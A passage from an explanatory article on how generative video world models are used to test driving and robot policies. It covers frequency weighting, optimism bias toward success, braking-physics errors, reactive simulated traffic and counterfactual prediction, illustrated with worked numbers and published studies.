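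Fine-tuning also prevents testers from estimating real-world frequencies by generating, say, a million ordinary drives and counting how many contain a mattress. NVIDIA deliberately tilted the training data towards rare clips, so its proportions differ from those on the road. Even the 5,000 clips it set aside for evaluation are balanced across categories such as cyclists, snow and railway crossings, rather than matching how often each occurs.

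A search varies a scenario to find a version that makes the policy fail. For a cut-in, the program might vary the gap and the other car's speed, run the policy, and use the results to choose the next values. This finds weaknesses far faster than random variation does. The search changes only the quantities its designer selected, while the type of event and the street stay fixed.

A search for scenarios that make a policy fail will also find errors in the simulator. Suppose a policy really fails in one variant in 10,000, while in one variant in 1,000 the video model makes another car vanish for a moment, causing a crash. The simulator would then cause ten of every eleven failures, so someone has to check the video before blaming the policy.

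### Rejecting bad generations

Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* lists near-collisions, sudden cut-ins and unpredictable pedestrians among the events that Wayve generates with its GAIA models. Wayve says that GAIA-3 can vary the ego vehicle's path and the kind of collision, and can also change the lighting, textures and weather while keeping the geometry and motion the same.

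Some generated tests are unusable. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports Wayve's statement that GAIA-3 reduced the rejection rate for synthetic tests fivefold. That could mean a fall from 50 to 10 per cent or from 5 to 1 per cent. The article does not explain who or what rejects a test, or why.

*Wayve* mentions that the company checks the consistency of generated scenes by how well they align with lidar point clouds, which are sets of measured distances to surrounding surfaces. If a kerb in the generated scene no longer lines up with the measured kerb, the model has distorted the street. This check suits World-on-Rails, where the surroundings should not move. It cannot assess an added car that the lidar never measured, or show whether a pedestrian's reaction is realistic.

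Rejection can also bias the results. If a policy fails 1 per cent of 800 tests in clear weather and 10 per cent of 200 tests in heavy rain, its overall failure rate is 2.8 per cent. If the check throws out half of the rainy tests because rain is hard to generate, the rate falls to 2.0 per cent, although the policy has not changed. Developers could guard against this by publishing rejection rates for each condition.

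No common standard yet requires that. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to evaluate world models for safety-critical use. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a British government-funded project to validate generative models for safety evaluation.

### Weighting failures by frequency

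Once testers have a set of possible scenarios, they can combine the results. If scenario $k$ occurs $f_k$ times per kilometre and the policy fails in a fraction $p_k$ of cases, the expected number of failures per kilometre is

$$\sum_k f_k\, p_k$$

Take a cut-in and a mattress that has fallen from a car roof.

| | Cut-in | Fallen mattress |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs once every | 1,000 km | 1,000,000 km |
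| Policy fails | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 time in 20 |
| Failures per km | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Failures per km if mattresses are ten times as common | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

In 1,000 generated tests of each scenario, the policy would fail about 50 times with the mattress and probably not at all with the cut-in. An engineer who looked only at those results would work on mattresses, although at the estimated frequencies cut-ins cause twice as many failures on the road. If mattresses are actually ten times as common as estimated, they cause five times as many failures as cut-ins. Mattresses would be the right priority if their true frequency were anything more than double the estimate.

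Generated tests help estimate $p_k$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one cut-in in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is more than any test track could run. OmniDreams takes 48 seconds on one processor to generate a 20-second rollout for four cameras, so generating 30,000 rollouts would take 400 hours.

Generated scenarios don't help estimate $f_k$, which has to come from real roads. If a developer's cars have met one mattress in a million kilometres, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 180,000 kilometres to one in 40 million. Over Waymo's 200 million miles, about 320 million kilometres, its cars would have met some 320 mattresses at the rate in the table, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 11 per cent. Waymo says it handles "one in a million events" every week. But a rate measured in one city may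 be badly wrong for another.

Smaller companies may have to rely on public statistics, which need careful reading. A Wayve press release carried by Automotive World puts the American crash rate at one per 535,000 miles and the share of crashes that involve a tree at 0.064 per cent. These figures imply one tree crash every 840 million miles. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there would be fewer than 4,000 tree crashes annually. About that many tree crashes are fatal each year, so the percentage probably leaves out the milder ones. Crash statistics also omit the situations that drivers handled successfully, which a driving policy will meet too.

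Frequencies also allow a tester to correct for a deliberately difficult set of tests. Suppose a designer draws scenarios with probability $q(x)$ when their real relative frequency is $Op(x)$. Each failure then counts with the weight $Op(x)/q(x)$, and the estimated failure rate over $n$ tests is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

For example, suppose 1 per cent of real cut-ins leave a gap of under five metres, and the designer raises that share to 50 per cent in the tests. If the policy fails in a tenth of the tight cut-ins and never in the others, it fails 5 per cent of the tests. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 1/50, so the estimated failure rate for real cut-ins is 0.1 per cent. The correction is exact only if the designer knows both the real probability $p(x)$ and the test probability $q(x)$. A search that keeps changing its choices until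 something fails may not have a usable $q(x)$, and nobody has a usable $p(x)$ for events as rare as meeting an elephant in Phoenix.

### Dangers absent from the data

Developers argue that general video models can simulate situations their own fleets have never recorded. Waymo points out that most driving simulators learn only from a company's own drives. Genie 3 learned from a huge, varied set of videos, and Waymo's further training carries that knowledge over to lidar.

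This is a good argument about how a scene looks. Many people have filmed elephants and many have filmed streets, and video models are good at combining the two. But although the fleet has not recorded an elephant, the model has very probably seen elephants elsewhere, so the example does not show that a model can produce a danger that nobody has filmed.

Behaviour is also harder than appearance to learn from ordinary video. Few videos show how an elephant reacts when an electric car creeps towards it at night, and a lifelike picture is no evidence that the simulated reaction is right. Generating lidar data requires a further inference, because ordinary video does not record how elephant skin reflects a laser pulse. Waymo could check the simulated reflections by scanning an elephant at a zoo, but it has no comparable way to check those from a tornado.

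Engineers write the prompts and choose what a search may vary, so a danger none of them has thought of will appear only by chance.

A partial remedy is to treat the elephant as one member of a larger class, such as big animals and objects that block a lane. A fleet can count how often it meets that class, which includes deer, loose horses and fallen ladders. If a policy stops for a generated elephant, a longhorn and a tumbleweed the size of a car, that is some evidence about how it handles the class. The mix of cases within the class still matters, because a deer that leaps out of a hedge is a harder test than an elephant standing in plain view. Premise 1 can hold for classes like this one. A generated tornado can still reveal a weakness in the policy, but no one can say how much that weakness adds to the real failure rate.

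## Whether generated physics responds correctly to actions

A test that starts from a realistic scene of known frequency can still give the wrong result if the video does not show what the policy's actions would really have caused. *Action fidelity* is how accurately the video shows these effects, and it is separate from visual realism. For example, if a policy brakes a second too late but the generated car still stops short of the crossing, the policy passes a test it should have failed, even though the shadows are correct and the lane markings are sharp.

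Common measures of video quality can miss whether a model responds correctly to actions. Ma and colleagues point out that a video in which nothing moves scores well for stability even though it ignores every action. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared 12 configurations of world models on robot tasks and found that visual quality was a poor guide to action fidelity. Ma and colleagues did find that models with better-looking video tended to get higher human scores for reproducing real rollouts, but some of that correlation arose because the scores also rewarded clean video.

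Action fidelity requires the robot or ego vehicle to move as commanded and whatever it touches to respond as it would in reality. A video can meet the first requirement but fail the second, for example if a gripper follows its commanded path exactly but lifts a cup it never gripped.

### Getting the action into the video

A robot policy's action is a short list of numbers, such as the next positions of the arm, while a video model works on a grid of image patches. Ma and colleagues compared ways of connecting the two on the same video model, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. They scored from 0 to 1 how closely the arm in the generated video followed the arm in the real recording.

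| How the action enters the model | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.158 |
| Cross-attention | 0.162 |
| Separate control branch (ControlNet) | 0.257 |
| Spatially aligned control maps | 0.353 |

Cross-attention lets every image patch use the action numbers, but the model has to learn which patches each number affects. Ma and colleagues suggest that information about appearance and content easily overwhelms the action. Cross-attention also made the videos more static, lowering a score for the amount of movement from 0.243 to 0.105.

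A control map removes most of the need for the model to infer how an action should appear in the image. Ordinary software uses the robot's geometry and the camera's position to draw the gripper's planned pose at the pixels where it should appear. The wrist cameras move with the arm, so their maps instead record the camera's position and each pixel's viewing direction. An encoder compresses the maps, and the model receives them stacked on the noisy video latents. The model therefore has control information for each part of the picture from the first denoising step. The world-scenario map in OmniDreams uses the same principle.

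The maps have to line up with the video. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot world model that also receives actions as rendered pictures. The paper reports that inaccurate camera positions in public robot datasets put the rendered arm in the wrong place. Correcting the camera positions reduced the average error in the gripper's position from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels on one dataset. If a video 320 pixels wide shows a metre of table, 4.6 pixels is 1.4 centimetres, which can still make a grasp miss.

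### Why failures turn into successes

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because teams filter out the failures or never record them. Driving datasets contain few crashes because people rarely crash. Xu, Hu and colleagues show in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) that a model trained on such data can do well in training without using the action.

Suppose that each situation $x$ in the training data comes with only one action, $a = \pi(x)$, the one that the demonstrator chose. Let $f(x,a)$ be any predictor of success or failure that uses the action. Now define a second predictor that uses only the situation:

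$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

The predictor that uses the action and the one that ignores it give the same prediction on every training example, so they have the same training error and the data give no reason to prefer the one that uses the action. This proof concerns a simplified predictor rather than a full video model, and it shows only that a model can ignore the action, not that it will. A model may still learn something about the effects of actions from similar situations in which different actions were taken.

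Yang and colleagues describe the likely result as a product of two influences on the generated video $\hat v$, given a starting image $o_0$ and an action $a$:

$$p(\hat v \mid o_0, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v \mid o_0)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v \mid o_0, a)$$

The first factor reflects how scenes like this usually continue, and the second reflects the effect of the action. Suppose 99 of every 100 recordings that began this way ended in a successful grasp, so the odds of success from the scene alone are 99 to 1. The gripper then closes beside the cup, which multiplies the odds of failure by 20. The combined odds of success are 99 to 20, so the model still generates a successful grasp 83 per cent of the time.

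Recorded drivers almost always slow down when brake lights come on ahead, so the training data contain very few examples of what happens when a driver accelerates instead. If the driving policy being tested accelerates, the model may still generate video of the vehicle slowing, or show the car ahead drifting out of the way. The errors are therefore likely to be worst for the unsafe actions that a safety test needs to detect.

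Yang and colleagues use the term *optimism bias* for a world model's tendency to show success after an action that should fail. They altered successful robot actions in six ways, including weakening the grip, releasing early and tilting the wrist, and found the bias across the systems they examined.

Xu and colleagues compared a world model's predictions with recordings of a real robot arm. They trained the model on successful demonstrations in the same scene, then gave it actions that had failed when the real arm carried them out. In 65 of 71 failures with a cup, the predicted outcome was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Closeness was measured as a numerical distance between compressed images, which somewhat exaggerates the problem. In a separate set of 15 failures, 13 predictions counted as successes by the distance measure and 8, still more than half, by the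 majority judgment of human raters.

A model can also miss the point at which a policy stops working. For *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed the position, angle or size of objects in a conventional simulator and found pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped. They then ran the same policies in seven world models. On the two-armed tasks, 95.2 per cent of the models' responses understated the drop. If moving a basket slightly makes a policy fail, a developer who relied on these models could easily conclude that the policy still works. Incorrect physics may not be the only cause, because the policies may have interpreted the generated images differently from the simulator's.

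Google DeepMind's version of Veo gave lower success rates than the real robots achieved, so generated tests do not always overestimate success. A developer therefore cannot correct the results by subtracting a standard allowance.

### Training on actions that fail

The obvious remedy is to train the model on more failures. Xu and colleagues produced failures by altering successful demonstrations. They kept the actions up to a chosen moment, changed the rest, and had the robot carry out the new sequence. They then trained the model on the recordings, including those in which the robot still succeeded.

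With the cup, this reduced the number of failures that the model showed as successes to 10 of 30, from 27 of 30 with extra training on successful demonstrations alone. Human raters saw no successes in the first 15 of these. The improvement did not clearly carry over to picking up a cube.

It can also make a model too pessimistic. In one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues reduced optimism bias from 80 to 30 per cent, but the share of real successes that the model predicted as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. On another set, optimism bias was only 2.5 per cent because the model predicted failure almost every time. Testers need both error rates, since a simulator that predicts failure for every policy is useless.

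This method needs a robot, or a trustworthy simulator, to carry out each failed action, which is practical with cups but not with knives near people. Li and colleagues avoid this requirement in DreamTrue. They change where a recorded arm movement ends, calculate joint movements that would take the arm there, and have the model generate the result. The exact outcome is unknown, but some mistakes are obvious, such as a cup rising with a gripper that missed it.

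People labelled such defects in thousands of generated videos, and Li and colleagues trained a second network to recognise them. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to train DreamTrue to generate videos with fewer defects.

The model generated videos for 160 altered actions before and after this stage, and three people checked each video. The share with a defect in how the robot and objects interacted fell from 48 to 6 per cent. The arm followed its commands about equally well before and after, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 out of 1, so the original fault was in how objects responded. A competing model, GE-Sim 2.0, had defects in 7.5 per cent of the same tests, so DreamTrue's method may not be the only way to achieve a defect rate this low.

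Li and colleagues also checked whether DreamTrue predicted the right outcome. In RoboTwin, a conventional robot simulator, four policies attempted three two-armed tasks with ordinary and unfamiliar surface textures. Each policy made ten attempts at each task with each type of texture. DreamTrue and an older world model, Ctrl-World, then generated videos from the same 240 action sequences, and people judged whether each video showed a success.

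| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate, in percentage points | 12.92 | 7.08 |
| Failures shown as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Overall bias in success rate, in percentage points | +5.42 | +0.42 |

Ctrl-World is another group's model with a different design, so the difference between the columns is not due to the new training stage alone. DreamTrue had also trained on RoboTwin data, and the correct answers came from RoboTwin rather than from real robots.

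DreamTrue's bias is almost zero because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancel out. That is fine for estimating an average success rate, but in a safety test, a false alarm about one attempt does not offset a missed accident in another, and DreamTrue still missed one failure in twelve.

The defect detector is also limited because it is given only the generated video, not the action that the model was given. If the gripper should have caught the cup but the video shows a believable miss, there is no defect to flag. Training with the detector can therefore help a model avoid impossible outcomes, but the detector often cannot distinguish the correct outcome from another possible one.

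### Unsafe driving from a conventional simulator

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) took unsafe driving from the CARLA simulator because developers cannot collect thousands of real crashes to train a driving model. The training data combined 88,000 CARLA clips, 85,000 real clips that included the car's path, and about four million other driving videos. In some of the CARLA clips, a competent program drove the car. In others, the program chose the steering and speed at random, so the car did things that rarely appear in videos of human driving.

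The next test used 540 real Waymo clips that the model had not trained on to measure how closely the generated view followed a given path. The error was 1.18 without the CARLA data and 0.86 with it. Even real footage had an error of 0.58 because the measuring method was imperfect, so the simulated data removed about half of the avoidable error.

Those paths came from ordinary human driving. Unsafe paths had no real video for comparison, so Yang and colleagues asked people which model's videos looked more realistic and followed the path better. People preferred ReSim by a wide margin. Viewers can see that a car left the road as commanded, but they cannot judge whether a real car would have rolled over.

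CARLA is more useful for teaching a model how the view changes when a car swerves than for teaching it what happens in a crash. The change in view is mostly geometry, which a game engine gets right. The outcome of a crash depends on the engine's physics, so a model that learns crashes from CARLA may also learn the engine's simplifications.

### Contact, small objects and tests of physics

Even large video models have trouble simulating contact between objects. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports that this is especially difficult with small objects, and gives the example of a Google DeepMind robot video in which a second object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling the first. Only a few pixels may show whether a gripper has closed around a key or pushed it aside, and compression can blur them. An object that appears from nowhere can also change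 the test, because the policy may make the robot reach for it or try to avoid it. The team expects training on more varied interactions to help.

General tests of physics in video models have become more demanding. *Cosmos 3* (2026) explains that Physics-IQ, an early benchmark, gives a model the start of a real recording and measures how closely the model's continuation matches what happened next. The original Physics-IQ study tested models such as Sora and Stable Video Diffusion. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes more recent models as markedly better.

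Newer benchmarks still show serious errors. *PVBench* (2026) tested six video models, including Seedance 2.5 and Wan 2.2, and scored physics separately from appearance and how well the video matched the request. The physics scores were generally lower, and some of the best-looking models ranked lower on physics. The models did particularly poorly on mechanics and conservation laws. For example, a video would violate conservation of momentum if a car lost speed in a collision without passing any momentum to the car it hit.

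*Principia* (2026) checks whether a video obeys relations that physical laws require. For example, two heavy balls dropped together from the same height should land together. The check uses only the generated video, so it doesn't require a matching recording. Video models produced attractive images that broke these relations.

In *Principia*, most vision-language models, which answer questions about images, did little better than guess when asked to tell physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones. The best was right 67 per cent of the time. A specially trained judge can be more reliable. The one Li and colleagues built for DreamTrue was right 83 per cent of the time about whether a video had interaction defects, though the videos it judged were different and probably easier.

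These benchmarks mostly test how a scene continues, not how it responds to a policy's actions. A model could do well on tests of falling balls and still show a car slowing down when the policy has not braked.

Larger models did not reliably follow actions better across the full *MiraBench* benchmark, though size seems to help objects keep their shape and material. In a small pilot study for the benchmark, people judged 24 per cent of videos from the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, to be physically consistent, and 42 per cent from the 14-billion-parameter version. Ma and colleagues more than doubled trajectory accuracy on one small model by changing how the action was fed into it, and Li and colleagues removed most interaction defects by changing the training. So far, those changes look more promising than size alone.

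### How a small braking error changes the verdict

Suppose a real car travelling at 50 km/h needs 14 metres to stop once its brakes take hold, but the generated video shows it stopping in 12.6 metres. Few viewers would notice this 10 per cent error.

Now put a pedestrian 13 metres ahead. The generated car stops 40 centimetres short, and the policy passes. The real car would hit the pedestrian. If it brakes steadily from speed $v_0$, needs a distance $d$ to stop and has only a distance $D$ available, its speed on impact is

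$$v = v_0\sqrt{1 - \frac{D}{d}} = 50\sqrt{1 - \frac{13}{14}} \approx 13 \text{ km/h}$$

Because of the square root, a stopping distance that is only 10 per cent too short can hide an impact at up to 32 per cent of the original speed. That is 16 km/h for this car, and 35 km/h for one that starts braking at 110 km/h.

The verdict is wrong only when the pedestrian is between 12.6 and 14 metres away. If the tests spread that distance evenly between 5 and 50 metres, about 3 per cent of the verdicts are wrong. A search for the policy's limits would concentrate on distances near the stopping distance. If it tested only between 12 and 16 metres, 35 per cent of the verdicts would be wrong, each one a collision recorded as a pass.

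Checks on routine driving could easily miss the fault. A driver who starts braking 30 metres from a crossing stops safely in both worlds.

### Leaving motion to a physics engine

A hybrid simulator can avoid this problem by calculating the braking distance outside the video model. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, for example, AlpaSim calculates it and the video model only draws the view. If the car stops too soon, engineers can inspect the equations and correct a number, which they cannot do with a video model's billions of parameters.

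DreamTrue uses ordinary geometry to determine where its robot arm should be, and the video model fills in the rest. Before the reinforcement learning stage, people found no defects in the robot itself in any of the 160 tests, but in almost half they found defects in its interactions with objects, whose behaviour was left to the video model.

For driving, a hybrid removes much of the problem, because most safety tests end before any collision. But the physics engine still needs accurate parameters. Braking distance, for example, depends on the grip between tyres and road, which varies with rain, temperature and wear. If the engine assumes 11 per cent too much grip, the stopping distance is 10 per cent too short and the result of the pedestrian example is wrong again. Developers can at least measure grip on a test track and repeat the simulated test with a range of values.

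The picture and the physics also have to match. A policy that brakes gently because the picture shows ice will stop too easily if the physics engine still uses the grip of dry asphalt. If the video model draws a stopped lorry one metre beyond its true position, the policy may brake too late and hit it. The engine would then correctly record a collision caused by the error in the picture. The video model also still determines how debris moves if the engine does not track it.

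Robots gain less from a hybrid of generated video and a physics engine because their tasks usually consist of handling objects. The hybrid needs a physical model of every object the robot might handle, and Mei and colleagues describe building these models as expensive. Using the physics engine to simulate cloth also removes one of the main reasons for using generated video.

A physics engine also cannot determine what other people will do. For example, it can calculate how quickly the car behind could stop, but not whether its driver will brake.

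## Whether generated people and vehicles react as real ones do

Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes at 40 km/h and ends up eight metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If both keep their speed, the car behind closes the gap in 2.9 seconds. A driver who reacts after one second can avoid the collision by slowing at 0.7 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. The required deceleration rises to 1.6 m/s² if the driver reacts after two seconds, and to 3.7 m/s² after two and a half. Ordinary brakes can do all of these, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how soon the driver responds.

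Premise 3 is that simulated road users respond as real ones do. This cut-in is a hard case for this premise because the driver behind reacts differently in each kind of simulator.

### The same cut-in in different simulators

With log replay, the driver behind continues at 50 km/h and hits the ego vehicle. Some of these collisions happen because the policy cut in too close, so a tester who ignored them all would miss real faults in the policy.

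*NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that *Alpamayo 1.5* had a collision rate of 6.9 per cent on one set of recorded scenes, and that a newer policy NVIDIA built from OmniDreams had a rate of 4.2 per cent. Collisions at the rear fell from 5.3 to 3.0 per cent, which accounts for 2.3 of the 2.7 points of improvement. How much of that gain would appear on a real road depends on whether the simulated drivers behind could brake.

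A separate traffic model can make them brake. DriveArena, a simulator that Seo and colleagues describe, uses one to update the positions of other vehicles before the video model draws them. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which presents a reconstruction-based simulator, controls traffic with two older sets of rules, IDM for speed and MOBIL for lane changes. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, calculates a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap ahead $s$ and the speed $\Delta v$ at which the gap is closing:

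$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's preferred speed and $s^*$ the preferred gap. The other settings are the maximum acceleration $a$, comfortable braking $b$, the gap when stationary $s_0$ and the time gap $T$.

With a preferred speed of 50 km/h, $a$ = 1.5 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s², $s_0$ = 2 metres and $T$ = 1.5 seconds, the preferred gap in the cut-in is 34 metres. The actual gap is 8 metres, so the formula gives a braking rate of 27 m/s², almost three times what tyres can manage on dry asphalt. Programmers can cap the rate, but even a capped emergency stop is much harder than the 0.7 m/s² that an attentive driver needs. The basic formula also has no reaction time, so the simulated driver is never distracted. A policy that habitually cuts in too close could pass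 every test because the simulated traffic always brakes in time.

*DecoupleGS* also describes a step that adjusts all the vehicles' paths to stop them from overlapping. If that step applies to the ego vehicle, it could remove the collision a tester is looking for.

In GAIA-2, the Wayve model that Russell and colleagues designed, the developer controlled whether the driver behind braked. In GAIA-4, the tester can have the simulator generate that driver's response by making the driver one of its optional reactive agents. But if the next car back still follows the recording, it may hit the braking car. The tester then has to make the following car reactive too, and perhaps the whole queue. The tester can keep most of the scene faithful to the recording only if the effects of a manoeuvre stay local, and someone has to judge in advance how far they will spread.

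### CausalDrive and polite traffic

In *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the video model itself determines how other vehicles react. It receives one forward-facing image, the ego vehicle's path and a written prompt describing how people drive, but no information about where other vehicles will go. With the same image and ego path, changing the prompt can make another driver give way politely at an intersection or rush through it. The prompt affects the whole scene, so a tester cannot use it to script one particular driver.

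Yan and colleagues built a collection of 20,000 clips to teach the model these reactions. Four-fifths came from recorded drives and the rest from CARLA, which supplied collisions and other dangerous events. They searched the recordings for pairs of cause and effect. They counted a cut-in as a pair if the ego vehicle crossed a lane boundary within 15 metres ahead of another vehicle, and that vehicle then braked harder than 1.5 m/s² or its time to collision suddenly dropped. Many ordinary cut-ins, where the driver behind eased off or didn't need to react, may meet neither condition, so the collection probably contains a larger share of strong reactions than real traffic does.

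In a test where the ego vehicle made aggressive manoeuvres such as forced cut-ins, other vehicles yielded in 82 per cent of CausalDrive's rollouts, compared with 12.5 per cent for an older world model, Vista, and none with log replay. Yan and colleagues count the other 18 per cent of CausalDrive's rollouts as false collisions. They do not compare these figures with how often real drivers yield to the same manoeuvres, so 82 per cent could be higher or lower than the real rate.

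The prompt for that test was also "Polite". The result shows that the model can produce considerate drivers on request, but a safety tester would usually want inconsiderate ones, because a policy that avoids collisions only in polite traffic relies on other drivers to correct its mistakes. Repeating the test with aggressive drivers would show how much the policy depends on that help. To turn the two results into a failure rate, the tester would still need to know how common each kind of driver is.

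CausalDrive generates only the forward view, so once the ego vehicle has passed a car, the video no longer shows whether that car's driver brakes.

### BirdDreams: a map alongside the video

BirdDreams, which Seo and colleagues presented in November 2026, can track that car because it generates a top-down map together with the forward camera video. It needs only one camera image to start. The map covers a square about 69 metres across with the ego vehicle in the middle, so it shows roughly 35 metres of road behind the vehicle. Vehicles appear as boxes, red at the front and blue at the rear.

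The map makes motion easier to learn. In camera video, a shift of ten pixels might mean half a metre for a nearby car and many metres for a distant one, and a lorry can hide the cars beyond it. On the map, one pixel always represents about 14 centimetres, and vehicles do not hide one another. But unlike camera video, the map doesn't show traffic lights or what objects look like.

BirdDreams uses two video transformers, one for each view, which remove noise from both videos at the same time. Both started as copies of a version of OmniDreams that receives no scene layout. At every layer, each patch of one video can draw information from patches of the other.

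During training, Seo and colleagues set the amount of noise separately for the map video and the camera video. Sometimes the map was nearly clean and the camera video was mostly noise, which trained the model to draw a street from known vehicle positions. At other times the reverse trained it to locate vehicles from their appearance. The training maps came from recorded road layouts and tracked vehicles in about 670 hours of driving.

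The ego vehicle's path enters through the map. Before generating a new chunk, the software takes the latest map frame and redraws it as it would look from each position on the path if nothing else moved. Suppose the ego vehicle was at position $p_r$ with heading $\theta_r$ in the latest frame, and will be at $p_t$ with heading $\theta_t$ at time $t$. The redrawn map fills the point $x$, measured in metres from the ego vehicle, with whatever the latest map showed at

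$$x_r = R(\theta_r)^{\mathsf T}\left(R(\theta_t)\,x + p_t - p_r\right)$$

where $R$ is a rotation. If the ego vehicle drives five metres straight ahead, the formula simply moves everything else back by five metres, or about 35 pixels.

In the cut-in, the car eight metres behind would appear 13 metres behind, which would be correct if it were parked. But it is travelling at 50 km/h, so it should be about 6.8 metres behind if its driver has not reacted, or a little further back if the driver has braked. Seo and colleagues trained the model on redrawn maps together with what happened next, so it learned to make this correction. Geometry accounts for the ego vehicle's movement, and the model predicts what everyone else does.

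In published examples, a following car slows after the ego vehicle cuts in, and a crossing car stops when the ego vehicle goes ahead. When the ego vehicle leaves no time to react, the rollout can end in a crash.

### What human raters thought

Seo and colleagues recruited 25 people to compare BirdDreams with a model that generated only camera video. They made 119 pairs of videos and showed each person 15, for a total of 375 judgments. Both models received the same starting image, the same road map and an ego path that differed from the recording. Neither received the paths of other vehicles. The researchers told participants that a crash could be realistic if there had been no time to avoid it.

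Participants found the vehicles' behaviour more realistic in the BirdDreams video in 57 per cent of comparisons, more realistic in the camera-only video in 24 per cent, and about the same in the rest. When they preferred one video, they listed the faults in the other.

| Fault, as a share of all 375 comparisons | Camera-only model | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as sliding or vanishing | 27% | 9% |
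| Unnatural driving, such as driving against traffic | 24% | 6% |
| No appropriate reaction | 19% | 11% |

People listed faults only in the video they liked less, so these figures don't show how often the faults occurred. BirdDreams was the less-liked video in only 24 per cent of comparisons, and people flagged a missing reaction in almost half of those (11 of every 24). For the camera-only model, the share was one-third (19 of 57). BirdDreams produced better videos overall, but a missing reaction was the most common complaint when it lost a comparison.

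Raters can also judge only whether a video looks realistic, so they can miss errors in how often a behavior occurs. If one real driver in twenty is distracted and brakes late, a simulator in which every driver brakes promptly is wrong, even though the braking looks realistic in each video.

### Comparing simulated traffic with recordings

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, tests whether a simulator produces a realistic mix of behaviour. Entrants receive about a second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds for every road user 32 times. They submit positions and headings rather than video. The scoring program makes histograms of features of the simulated traffic, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a collision occurs. It then uses each histogram to calculate how probable the recorded behaviour was.

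For example, suppose a following car slowed to between 40 and 42 km/h in reality. If it did so in 24 of the 32 simulations, the simulated probability of that outcome is 0.75. A simulator in which every driver brakes would score well on that scene but badly on one where the real driver kept going. The challenge combines the results for all the features into one score.

This is a better measure of realism than asking people whether a video looks right, but the comparison is always with traffic around a car that was driving normally. Waymo's car presumably rarely pulls out eight metres ahead of a faster vehicle, so a simulator could score very well and still be wrong about what happens when a bad policy pulls out like that.

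### The outcome that nobody recorded

Better scoring cannot fully solve this problem, for reasons that apply to every recorded drive:

1. At each moment, the ego vehicle did one thing.
2. The recording shows how other people behaved after that action.
3. A closed-loop test is most useful when the policy does something else.
4. The recording therefore does not contain the reaction that the test needs, and nobody can return to that moment to obtain it.

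In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between *interventional* and *counterfactual* questions. An interventional question is about what tends to happen when a car in a given situation accelerates, while a counterfactual question is about what would have happened in one particular episode if the car had accelerated. Waymo asks a counterfactual question when it uses its model to examine whether its car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

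Let $H$ be the recording up to the moment when the action changes, $F^+$ the rest of the recording, $a'$ the new action and $Y$ the resulting video. The counterfactual prediction and the usual output of a world model are then

$$p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(Y \mid H, a')$$

The usual output does not use $F^+$. If a car pulled out of a side street in the second half of the recording, a model that receives only the first half has no information that the car was coming, so it may generate an empty street. The video would be plausible, but it would not show whether the ego vehicle could have avoided that car.

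To measure this, Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, where they could rerun the same scene. They ran each scene with the original action, with the new action, and with the new action but without the event. They then compared one second of generated video with the last two runs. A score of 0 means the video matches the run without the event, and 1 means it matches the run with the event, which is the correct result. When a car emerged from a side street, Vista scored 0.29 and another world model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.25. Both models date from 2024, so these scores may not apply to newer ones such as Waymo's.

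Zhang and colleagues then supplied the missing evidence from the later part of the recording. Their software estimated distances in that footage, used these to place the recorded pixels in 3D, and showed them from the ego vehicle's new position. The world model filled in only what the camera had not seen. Across all 186 cases, this raised Vista's score from 0.38 to 0.70 and DrivingWorld's from 0.31 to 0.67, without retraining either model.

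All the other vehicles in these tests followed a script regardless of what the ego vehicle did. Zhang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that human drivers take about a second to react, so the original behaviour is a reasonable guide for the first second. By the same reasoning, log replay is roughly right for the first second of the cut-in. But the collision comes at 2.9 seconds, and what happens between the first second and the collision depends on a reaction that was not recorded.

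### When an action changes the scene

A world model can also confuse cause and effect. Human drivers usually accelerate because the road ahead is clear, so acceleration and clear roads go together in recordings. If a driving policy accelerates towards a queue, a model that has learned this association may generate video in which the queue clears.

The confusion arises when drivers know something that the model does not. Let $w$ be the full state of the world, including whatever the camera missed. The prediction that a model learns from recordings and the one that a test needs are

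$$p(Y \mid H, a) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid H, a)\; p(Y \mid w, a)$$

$$p(Y \mid H, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid H)\; p(Y \mid w, a)$$

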